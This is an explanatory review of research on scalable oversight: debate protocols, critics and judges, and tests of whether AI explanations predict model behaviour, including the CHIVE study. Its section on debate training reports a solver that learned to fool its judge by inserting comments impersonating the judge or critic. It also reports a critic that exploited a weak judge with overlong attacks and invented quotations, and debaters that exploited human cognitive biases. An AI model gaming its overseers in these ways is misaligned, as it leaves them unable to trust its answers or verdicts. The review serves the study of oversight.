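Checking an explanation is not enough if the person who supplies it can choose among many true ones. *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* (Zhou and Joachims, 2023) showed this with records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. In its scenario, a system labels each defendant as having a low or high risk of reoffending, and the system's owner has to justify the label.

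Each justification is a simple comparison, for example that people with a felony charge and two earlier juvenile felony convictions reoffend significantly less often than defendants in general. It can mention only two or three features, and none of them can be age, sex or race. The difference must also be statistically significant in public records, so a defendant who checks them will find that the justification is true.

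The owner searches every combination of features and picks a comparison that supports the label. With so many comparisons, some will be significant by chance, and a defendant who sees only one can't tell how many the owner tried. For 846 of the 1,235 defendants in the test set, or 68%, the owner could justify either label.

The owner could justify the label that matched what the defendant later did in 92% of cases and the opposite label in 77%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, even though every justification is true. The ratio is even lower for someone who wants to know whether the system is fair. Zhou and Joachims simulated a system that assigned risk purely by race, and its owner could justify 88% of its decisions without mentioning race, compared with 91% for a real commercial system's labels.

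Jessica reports a related argument from a talk by the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg. Standard attribution methods can give very different explanations of the same prediction, so a company that refused someone a loan can choose a method that gives an explanation it likes. A legal right to an explanation does little to prevent this.

Defendants who compared their justifications would find contradictions, because a justification for one person's low-risk label may also fit someone with a high-risk label. Zhou and Joachims took all the defendants each justification fitted and measured what share of their decisions agreed with it. When justifications used up to three features, the average was 67% for the commercial system, 62% for the racist one and 50% for random decisions. A system that predicted every defendant's behaviour perfectly also averaged only 67%. Simple rules have exceptions,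 so an auditor who finds contradictions can't tell whether the owner is hiding something or has merely simplified the explanation.

Auditors learned more when they wrote the explanations themselves. When Zhou and Joachims allowed justifications to mention race, agreement rose from 62% to 92% for the racist system, but only from 67% to 69% for the commercial one. The more detailed justifications were also more often unique to one defendant, which makes small improvements hard to interpret, but a 30-point rise is hard to miss. This comparison requires the decisions and the facts of each case, but no explanation from the system's owner.

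## Testing whether debate separates right from wrong

In Zhou and Joachims' scenario, the owner of the risk system could justify almost any label partly because nobody with the same records argued for the opposite one, as an opponent in a debate would. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue over the answer to a question in front of a judge, who decides which of them is right. The winner earns a reward, so the procedure can train models as well as check their answers. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, present debate as a way to help when people find it hard to judge an AI's proposed solutions. A single assistant can also argue for both answers, but in a debate each side reads the other's case and tries to refute it.

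### Why a false case might be harder to defend

The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose a model wrongly answers that a lease lets a residential tenant leave early, and quotes a clause that seems to prove it. An opponent can quote the next clause, which limits the first one to commercial tenants. If the answer were right, the opponent would find no such clause. The model's opening argument might look equally good in either case, but the judge will see a limiting clause only if the answer is wrong.

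An opponent helps the judge separate right answers from wrong ones only if its attacks succeed more often against the wrong ones. As an invented example, suppose opening arguments convince the judge 90% of the time, whether the answer is correct or wrong. If the opponent then defeats 10% of the convincing correct cases and 60% of the convincing wrong ones, the judge still accepts 81% of correct answers and 36% of wrong ones, and the likelihood ratio rises from 1 to 2.25. If the opponent defeats half of each, the judge accepts fewer answers but the ratio stays at 1.

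Debate could also make long arguments easier to judge. The debaters can narrow their dispute to one step, and the judge then has to check only that step.

### When neither side can find the flaw

The main theoretical objection to debate is the obfuscated arguments problem, in which an argument for a false conclusion may be too large for anyone to find the flaw. Suppose a debater derives a false conclusion from 100 smaller claims, exactly one of which is false, and finding the false one would take more computation than either debater has. The honest opponent can tell that the conclusion is wrong, but if it has to choose one claim to attack, it will choose a true one 99 times out of 100 and lose.

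In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), one debater, the prover, still breaks the problem into smaller claims, but the other, the estimator, gives a probability for each claim instead of picking one to attack. The prover can then challenge any of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate moves to that claim.

In the example, the estimator can give every claim a 99% chance of being true. These are fair odds if nobody can tell the claims apart, so the prover gains nothing on average by challenging one unless it knows where the flaw is. Yet if each claim independently has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that all 100 are true is only 37%. This gives the judge a reason to doubt the conclusion, even though nobody has found the error.

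The same arithmetic would also discredit a correct proof with 100 steps, because a dishonest estimator could assign each step a probability of 99%. The guarantee therefore assumes stability, which means that a correct answer must have some supporting argument that survives small changes in the probabilities. Several independent pieces of evidence might meet this condition, but a long chain of steps that must all be correct might not. The guarantee also requires the honest debater to have about as much computing power as its opponent, and the judge to get the smallest claims right.

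The last of these assumptions is doubtful for human judges, and well-chosen rewards may not be enough in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on this protocol with questions about long texts. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

Most other debate experiments use problems where a capable critic can find the error, so they are weak evidence about obfuscated arguments either way.

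### How to run the test

A tester needs questions with known answers and should make debaters defend the right and the wrong answer equally often. The judge chooses an answer before and after reading the debate. Other judges read a consultancy, in which only one model argues, and others read no argument. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes a related score for comparing such set-ups, based on how much each favours a truthful agent over a deceptive one.

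Asking a judge to choose between two answers has an advantage over asking them to accept or reject one. The judge can't accept both, so a tendency to accept answers can't raise accuracy. A judge who always believes the more fluent debater will score 50% if fluency is unrelated to the truth. Accuracy also converts into a likelihood ratio, which is the share of right choices divided by the share of wrong ones. An accuracy of 60% gives a ratio of 1.5, and 75% gives 3.

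Speaking order can bias the result. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that judges favoured whichever debater spoke second. It is safer to have both debaters write each round at the same time and to show every debate in both orders.

The debaters also have to be good at persuasion. Kovařík and Carey would judge a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer, because a system rewarded for persuasion will search for that answer. A test in which debaters argue poorly for wrong answers therefore makes a protocol look safer than it is.

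### Early debates about stories the judge could not read

The first experiments with people used multiple-choice questions about short stories. In two studies from 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two rounds did not help people answer. Michael and colleagues (2023) had more success with longer debates. As the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains, only the debaters had read the story, which was 5,000 to 8,000 words long, but they could show the judge certified quotations from it. In consultancy, a single expert had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies.

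Khan and colleagues reported a similar advantage for AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of an argument and kept the best. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, which is encouraging because it means the extra persuasive skill helped the correct side more. Human judges also did better than AI judges.

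But hidden evidence gives the honest debater an unusual advantage, because a genuine quotation is easy to trust and hard to explain away, and the judge couldn't have found it alone. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the debaters supplying evidence rather than from the judge evaluating arguments better. Debate helps less when judges can see the whole text. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on mathematics, code and logic, where nothing was hidden, and found that debate did not reliably beat having the judge answer directly. Debate sometimes did worse, especially when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

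An overseer should therefore ask whether the judge lacks information or the ability to understand it. The judges in the story debates were more like a manager who hasn't read a thousand pages of records than one who has read a proof and can't follow it.

### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate with no information hidden. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The test used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles, all with answers a computer could check. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard only from the model that wrote the solution.

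They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and wrong solutions. F1 for wrong solutions combines the share of rejected solutions that were wrong with the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejected. Macro-F1 averages this score with the matching one for correct solutions.

The last two columns of the table show how often the judge worked through the problem itself instead of repeating what it had read. Elasky and colleagues measured this in a sample of the correct verdicts.

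| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

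Debate helped significantly in the first three pairings and had no clear effect in the other two. The size of the gain depends on the wording of the judge's instructions, since a simpler prompt reduced the gain in the first pairing to 7.3 points.

In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges endorsed fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many correct ones as before. The judges had therefore become better at telling right from wrong, not just stricter. In JUPE, by contrast, plain justifications led judges to accept more solutions of both kinds. If a judge had been accepting 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, reducing the 40% to 30% would raise the likelihood ratio from 2.25 to 3.

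Elasky and colleagues give two conditions for success. First, the critic must be better at recognising wrong solutions than the judge is when it reads the solution alone. Being better at checking answers than at producing them isn't enough, since that was true of a model in all five pairings and some still failed. Second, the judge must treat the critic's objections as claims to check. In the failed pairings, judges checked less once a critic had spoken, and often summarised the disagreement instead of settling it.

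Both conditions held in all three successes and neither held in the two failures, so we can't tell from the experiment which one matters more, or whether both merely reflect more capable models. Elasky and colleagues describe the pattern differently in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update that adds mathematics. They say debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of capability. Anyone who wants to use debate can measure the critic and judge separately beforehand, which takes fewer resources than running a full set of debates.

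Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed all the later rebuttals, the judges in the successful pairings reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time. For a single decision, one independent critique may therefore be as useful as a debate. The critic was also free to agree, and its mistakes were mostly failures to object rather than invented objections. A critic that has to attack every solution might behave differently.

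### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

In the experiments with stories, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and few developers would deploy a model that did so. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that the poor results for consultancy come from this requirement. They add that many of the human judges' mistakes in the study by Michael and colleagues arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

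Judge accuracy in consultancy depends heavily on whether the consultant's side is assigned at random or chosen by the consultant. A judge who believes everything the consultant says will score 50% if the side is random, but 75% if the consultant chooses its side and is right 75% of the time. A debate that leads to 65% accuracy would look better than the first consultancy and worse than the second, although the judge can't tell right from wrong in either consultancy.

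For this reason, Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy, in which the model defends whatever answer it has produced. Debate still did better in three of the five pairings, so its advantage there doesn't depend on weakening the alternative. Adding a second independent consultant didn't eliminate debate's advantage on the programming problems, which suggests that the benefit came from criticism and not just from more computation.

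Forced advocacy, unlike open consultancy, measures how well a judge would cope with a model that knows the right answer but argues for another. Open consultancy measures whether adding a critic improves on what developers would otherwise do, at least while the model is trying to be correct. A tester worried about deception needs both tests, and should compare discriminability rather than accuracy when the consultant is right more than half the time.

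### People who start with the wrong belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge statements about ten little-known technologies, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half began with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

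Debate significantly raised accuracy, from 41.3% to 57.6%. After a consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but people became more confident.

This comparison probably overstates the benefit of debate. The debate group's percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, so the group happened to start well below 50%. If they had tossed a coin the second time, their accuracy would have risen by almost nine points on average. The consultancy group, with about 80 people, did not start that low, so guessing would not have raised its accuracy as much. The two groups' final accuracies differ by nine points, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

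Carro and colleagues' other data give a steadier estimate. Two more groups read a debate and answered again before discussing it with other judges. Going by the percentages, 157 of the 324 people in all three groups were right before the debate (48%) and 190 were right afterwards (59%). That is clearly better than chance, but the likelihood ratio of a verdict is only about 1.4. People who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of people were that confident.

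Taking a vote among several judges raised accuracy to 62.5%, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by the judges' confidence. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

### AI judges, and when wrong answers spread

The results for AI judges in the same study were mixed. These judges had no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
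|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy harmed Claude Sonnet 4 about as much as debate did. Carro and colleagues suggest that most of these models already had the facts, so a debate could add little and might lead them to abandon a correct answer. Debate may be more useful to a judge who lacks information than to one who has to give up a belief.

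They also used instructions to give AI judges true or false beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 became more entrenched after a debate, with its accuracy rising from 91% to 93% when it began with true beliefs and falling from 13% to 8% when it began with false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected itself more often, and its accuracy rose from 4% to 20% when it began with false beliefs. It is hard to know how much of this change came from persuasion, because the instructions told the models both to argue from a perspective and to revise it if they saw strong reasons.

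The most worrying result comes from panels of judges that discussed a debate after reading it. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone held the correct answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong answer switched to the correct one 17.7% of the time. The gap was similar in panels of seven. Wrong positions thus seemed more persuasive than right ones, whereas debate depends on right positions being more persuasive.

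But this was a conversation among judges, not a contest between debaters with opposite incentives. Carro and colleagues note that the models may also have held the false beliefs more firmly. The pattern reversed when the panels mixed different models, with lone judges who held false beliefs being the ones more likely to switch. A developer who uses several AI judges should therefore choose different models and count their votes separately, since copies of one model may persuade each other to make the same mistake.

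### What else wins debates

A debater that believes a falsehood isn't lying when it argues for it, and may argue as well as an honest opponent argues for the truth. In a 2025 study, Carro and colleagues separated belief from truth by using questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They first recorded which side each of four models took, and kept the 145 questions on which every model's answer stayed consistent when the question was reworded. The models then debated both sides before an AI judge.

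Models won more often when they argued for what they believed. This supports the idea behind debate as long as the models' beliefs are mostly true. If both debaters share a false belief, the wrong side would have the advantage. Another AI judge compared pairs of arguments by the same model and rated those that went against the model's beliefs as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. So a well-made argument isn't a sign that the model believes it. When models could choose a side, they tended to pick the one that suited the judge's described character over the one they had favoured before.

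A debater can also exploit the judge's cognitive biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges sided with a debater who did this in 121 of 196 debates (62%). Only 13 of the judges' 194 written comments mentioned a bias, and in 8 of those 13 cases the judge still chose the debater who exploited biases.

Judges who based their decision on inconsistencies in a debater's story did better, choosing the biased debater in only 2 of 8 cases. But eight cases are very few, and some of these judges may have preferred the other debater before they looked for inconsistencies. A better test would tell half the judges in advance to look for them.

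### Training models to debate

Debate was originally a training method, and training puts more pressure on the judge than any single test. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judges answered questions about stories more accurately when models were trained to debate copies of themselves. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reported a more demanding experiment with difficult mathematics.

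The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and earned a reward based on how many of eight judgments accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned whatever share of the reward the solver lost. Neither player saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

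In ordinary training, the solver learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less. The solver began to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and did so in almost every solution by 60% of the way through training. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and didn't collapse afterwards, compared with peaks of 72.6% without debate and 77.3% when the solver trained on the correct answers. The difference in peaks is small, but stability matters more because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

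The critic learned to exploit the judge too. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of its attacks, it wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, although they leave less room to explain a subtle error. The critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because agreeing reduced its reward. Against a weaker judge, it made up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made that judge's verdicts more reliable, so rebuttals may help more in training than in Elasky and colleagues' one-off decisions.

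Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will exploit the judge unless something restrains it. They mention another team's experiment in which the solver improved while the critic fooled the judge with baseless objections. A critic like that can make a judge reject correct answers as readily as wrong ones, so testers should track how often the judge rejects each kind throughout training.

Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the correct answers available. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but when it was trained to convince the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. Whatever the reason, a critic that can recognise the truth can't necessarily get a weak judge to accept it.

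### Letting the debaters change their minds

If a debate is too hard to judge, the debaters could try to resolve their disagreement themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with two models that give different answers, one of them correct. Each model looks for the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree, and may adopt the other's answer instead of defending its own to the end. A judge then reads the discussion and decides. On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after ordinary debates.

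That doesn't show the judges became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the models agree on the correct answer in 45% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 20% and remain divided in 35%. A judge who accepts every agreement and otherwise tosses a coin would be right 62.5% of the time. Jiang and colleagues report in their own analysis that, when the models usually reach agreement, accuracy depends mainly on the models and only weakly on the judge.

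This is a sensible way to get better answers from honest models, but it gives up some of the protection an opponent is supposed to provide. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions and reason reliably, and they consider their method and debate similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model. But two models that share a mistake, or cooperate in a deception, could present the judge with an agreed wrong answer that no opponent would challenge.

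## Testing explanations by the predictions they make

GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". This explanation is hard to fault on its own, but it implies that the model would also continue straight if the men and women changed places. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) swapped the two groups in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, and the model swerved into the men.

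An explanation helps a reader predict a model's output only if it implies which changes to the input would alter that output and which would not. An explanation that fits every answer can't do this. If the same words could also defend swerving, a reader can't use them to predict when the model would swerve. The model's behaviour on the changed input shows whether the prediction was right, so nobody has to judge how convincing the explanation is.

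### From an explanation to a prediction

Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation lets someone predict what the model would do on changed inputs. Chen, Zhong and colleagues measured it for explanations in ordinary language in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, explaining that most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is not common there. A reader would infer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it isn't.

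Chen and colleagues score an explanation on precision and generality. Precision is the share of a reader's inferences from the explanation that match the model's real answers, and generality is the variety of questions it lets a reader answer. Both matter because an explanation that covers very little can still be precise.

In one study, a model was made to explain the answer it had rejected, on questions it had got right. Predictions based on its normal explanations were correct 83.4% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the forced ones. People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with its precision, the share of predictions from it that were correct, although the raters agreed with each other moderately well (0.38). So testing predictions can catch an explanation for an answer the model doesn't hold, which a reader judging by plausibility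 might miss.

It won't necessarily catch an honest mistake, since an accurate description of the model can come with a wrong answer.

To run it, a tester:

1. records the model's output and the explanation;
2. chooses edits to the input, including some that should have no effect if the explanation is right;
3. has a predictor, which may be a person or another model, predict the result of each edit without the explanation and then with it;
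4. runs each edited input many times, because a language model's output varies from run to run;
5. compares the two sets of predictions with the results.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same predictor with and without the explanation, so the explanation is the only difference. Mayne and colleagues, like Denamganaï, divide the improvement by the room for improvement. They use the accuracy without the explanation as the floor.

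### An example with four edits

Suppose a language model sorts messages to a clinic and marks one as urgent in 27 of 30 runs. A 71-year-old with chest pain sent it at 3 a.m. and ended it with "please help". Explanation A is that the model treats anything sent at night as urgent. Explanation B is that it used the patient's age, symptoms, tone and timing.

| Edit | Urgent after the edit | Did it matter? | Predicted without explanation | Predicted from A | Predicted from B |
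|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a.m. becomes 3 p.m. | 3 of 30 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chest pain becomes a sore knee | 25 of 30 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Age 71 becomes 35 | 28 of 30 | No | No | No | Yes |
| "Please help" removed | 26 of 30 | No | No | No | Yes |

The predictor gets two of four right without an explanation, all four with A and one with B. The gain is 100% for A and −50% for B, though a doctor would probably find B more sensible. If the tester had tried only the first edit, A and B would have tied, because it takes edits that should have no effect to expose an explanation that mentions everything.

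Comparing these predictions with ones made without an explanation also shows how much the explanation adds. If chest pain had been the real cause, an explanation that named it would have been true but added little, because the predictor had already guessed it. A single run of each edit would not have been enough, since the model left the original message unmarked in 3 of 30 runs. Even with 30 runs before an edit and 30 after, the margin of error on the change can reach 25 percentage points.

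### When the explanation gives away the answer

In some tests, the predictor guesses the output for the same input that the explanation is about, so an explanation can score well by repeating the answer. One question in Hase, Zhang and colleagues' *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. The model picked "exhaustion" and explained that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. Anyone could recover the answer from that explanation without reading the question.

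Hase and colleagues count an explanation as leaking if a predictor can guess the output from the explanation alone. They then work out how much explanations improve accuracy over the question alone, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and average the two:

leakage-adjusted simulatability = ½ × (improvement for leaking explanations + improvement for the others)

With explanations from one method, the predictor was right 93.7% of the time on a task about pairs of sentences. But the score adjusted for leakage was −15.8 points, because the explanations that did not leak the answer tended to mislead the predictor.

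Explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on the other, so leaking is not a fault in itself. The second figure also shows a weakness of the score, because the 3% of explanations that didn't leak determine half of the result. Crowdworkers' quality ratings were most closely related to whether the explanation leaked the answer, which is another reason not to rely on ratings.

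Predicting the output for a changed input removes the most obvious leak, but others remain. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models learn from explained examples and then predict a classifier's output on new texts. Testers sometimes replace class names with labels such as "Class_1" to stop the predictors from classifying the texts themselves. In this study, a dummy explanation that revealed only which name belonged to which label beat every real explanation method.

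With the names visible, explanations made little difference. The classifier had got half of the test items wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct answer would have scored only 0.5. On several datasets, predictors scored above 0.7 without any examples or explanations, apparently because they made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Poché and colleagues recommend including a dummy explanation that leaks the labels, and testing on more of the model's errors.

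### Mixed results before CHIVE

Mayne and colleagues report the best results so far for models' explanations of their own answers. They gave 18 models records of patients, employees and other people, along with moral dilemmas, and asked for a yes-or-no judgment and an explanation. Five other models then predicted each model's judgment on a similar case that differed in at most two features. Seeing the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which is 11% to 37% of the room for improvement.

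These explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues attribute this to self-knowledge. It may only show that a model's explanations and answers come from the same general beliefs, which another model may not share. Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors, as the one about the car did.

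An earlier test, *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), found no benefit from explanations. GPT-4 predicted how two small language models would answer yes-or-no questions on 12 safety-related topics. It received ten answered examples, with or without explanations of those answers, but never an explanation for the question it had to predict, so no explanation could give away the answer to that question. The explanations were the models' own stated reasons, two kinds of feature attribution, and similar questions with different answers.

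The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probability of "yes" is from the real one. A perfect prediction scores 0. The score averaged 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other without explanations, and was between 0.08 and 0.10 with them. People who tried a sample of the same predictions did not benefit from the explanations overall either.

A null result like this might only mean that the predictor can't use explanations. Mills and colleagues checked this by inventing a "model" that followed a simple formula. A rough description of the formula lowered GPT-4's divergence from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights lowered it to 0.16. GPT-4 could therefore use a good explanation. Mayne and colleagues may have found a different result because they used newer models or compared nearly identical cases.

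### CHIVE: what would have changed the behaviour?

Both of these tests use questions that researchers picked in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, wanted to test explanations of odd things that models do in ordinary use. Their procedure, CHIVE, has four steps:

1. Run a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
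2. Have a second model read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an AI agent carry out 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each one it edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and counts how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have a judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

For example, a user asked Gemma-3-27B about code with a function that picks a random number. Given the values 10 and 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma's answer gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The code called the two values "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

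Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results as ground truth, because many of the agent's explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item claims that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The true claims are about edits that changed it by at least 50 points, and the false ones are about edits that changed it by at most 15. The false claims are hard to dismiss because the agent had selected those edits as promising enough to try.

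A predictor read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It then repeated the estimates with up to five uses of a tool that reads the model's activations: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or a sparse autoencoder. The scores below are for 1,294 claims about Gemma. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
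|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools did not help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, either. Letting the predictor use a tool more often, or read more positions in the text, made no significant difference. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

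### Why the tools did not help

The tools' outputs almost always describe both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that the edit would change, but the predictor can usually get both from the conversation. It needs information about whether the feature causes the behaviour, which the outputs almost never provide. An AI judge found an explicit causal statement in the NLA's output for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Including the output for every word of the conversation, not just the positions that the predictor had chosen, raised the share to 1.2%.

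Vaguer clues were more common. The judge found at least one supporting clue of this kind for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Such a clue would be some evidence on its own, but it mostly repeated what the conversation already showed. Adding the clues to the predictor's own estimate improved the score by only 0.001.

The predictors used the tools, which changed Claude's verdict on 8% to 16% of claims, sometimes for the better. In one case, Gemma wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to prevent the computer from optimising it. The NLA's descriptions suggested a memorised association, and the predictor correctly concluded that Gemma would make the same mistake without the surrounding code. In another case, the descriptions misled the predictor. Gemma had to look up a channel on the streaming site Twitch, but the user had not named one, and it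 chose "xqc", a famous streamer. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The predictor had thought this more likely than not until it saw the NLA's descriptions, which mentioned many famous streamers.

With the NLA, Claude's acceptance rate fell from 73% to 63% for true claims and from 26% to 19% for false ones. The descriptions made Claude less ready to believe that an edit would matter, but no better at telling true claims from false ones. In signal detection terms, its criterion for accepting a claim rose from 0.02 to 0.27, while d′, which measures discrimination, hardly changed (1.26 to 1.21).

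### How far the result reaches

Karvonen and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, partly defend the tools. They argue that the test is only a proxy, since anyone who can run the model could try the edit instead of predicting its effect. Developers need these tools most when they can't check the answer another way. The behaviours in CHIVE are also mostly simple, such as coding mistakes, and a model may represent a complicated plan to fool a grader more clearly than the cause of a simple mistake.

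Developers also often use the tools to learn what a model believed, for instance whether it saw getting around its permissions as legitimate. But as Karvonen and colleagues point out, learning that it did is reassuring only if the model would have respected its permissions had it believed otherwise, and the tools did not help with predictions of that kind.

In a note with the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers says that the test was fair and the result counts against such tools, but that it didn't test the strongest case for them. A better case would be a model that avoids harming someone only because it suspects it is being tested. To check this by editing the prompt, researchers would need a realistic scenario in which the model could kill somebody, which is very hard to write.

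These are good reasons to think CHIVE could underestimate the tools, but they are not evidence that the tools work in the harder cases. The successes that led Karvonen and colleagues to choose these tools came from models researchers had trained to hide something, such as a secret word. The secret is easy to spot because it shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt, among many other things the tool also describes.

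The best possible score on CHIVE is unknown, because the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them. This limits what the scores show about any one predictor, but it doesn't explain why predictors with tools did no better than those without.

### Training models to predict their own behaviour

The same experiments can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on roughly 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, each with a yes-or-no answer, and trained the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on roughly 40,000 such claims about itself. Both models became much better at judging new claims, including claims about conversations from a different source, and came close to Claude Opus 4.8.

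The training also carried over to planted hints, which it had not included. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" almost every time when asked whether removing a hint would change its answer. Afterwards, when the hint was a user's opinion about who was at fault in a quarrel, it answered "yes" for 82% of the hints that had changed its answer and 9% of those that had not. With exam questions the rates were 83% and 53%, so a "yes" was much weaker evidence that the hint had mattered. The larger model still under-reported the influence of hints, answering "yes" for only 11% of the opinions and 45% of the exam hints that had changed its answer.

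To test whether these models had learned to look inward, Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, and it predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well as Qwen did. The reverse experiment gave the same result. The training therefore seems to have taught the models how Qwen or Llama usually behaves, which an outsider can learn too. Training a model to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with specific predictions that were often wrong.

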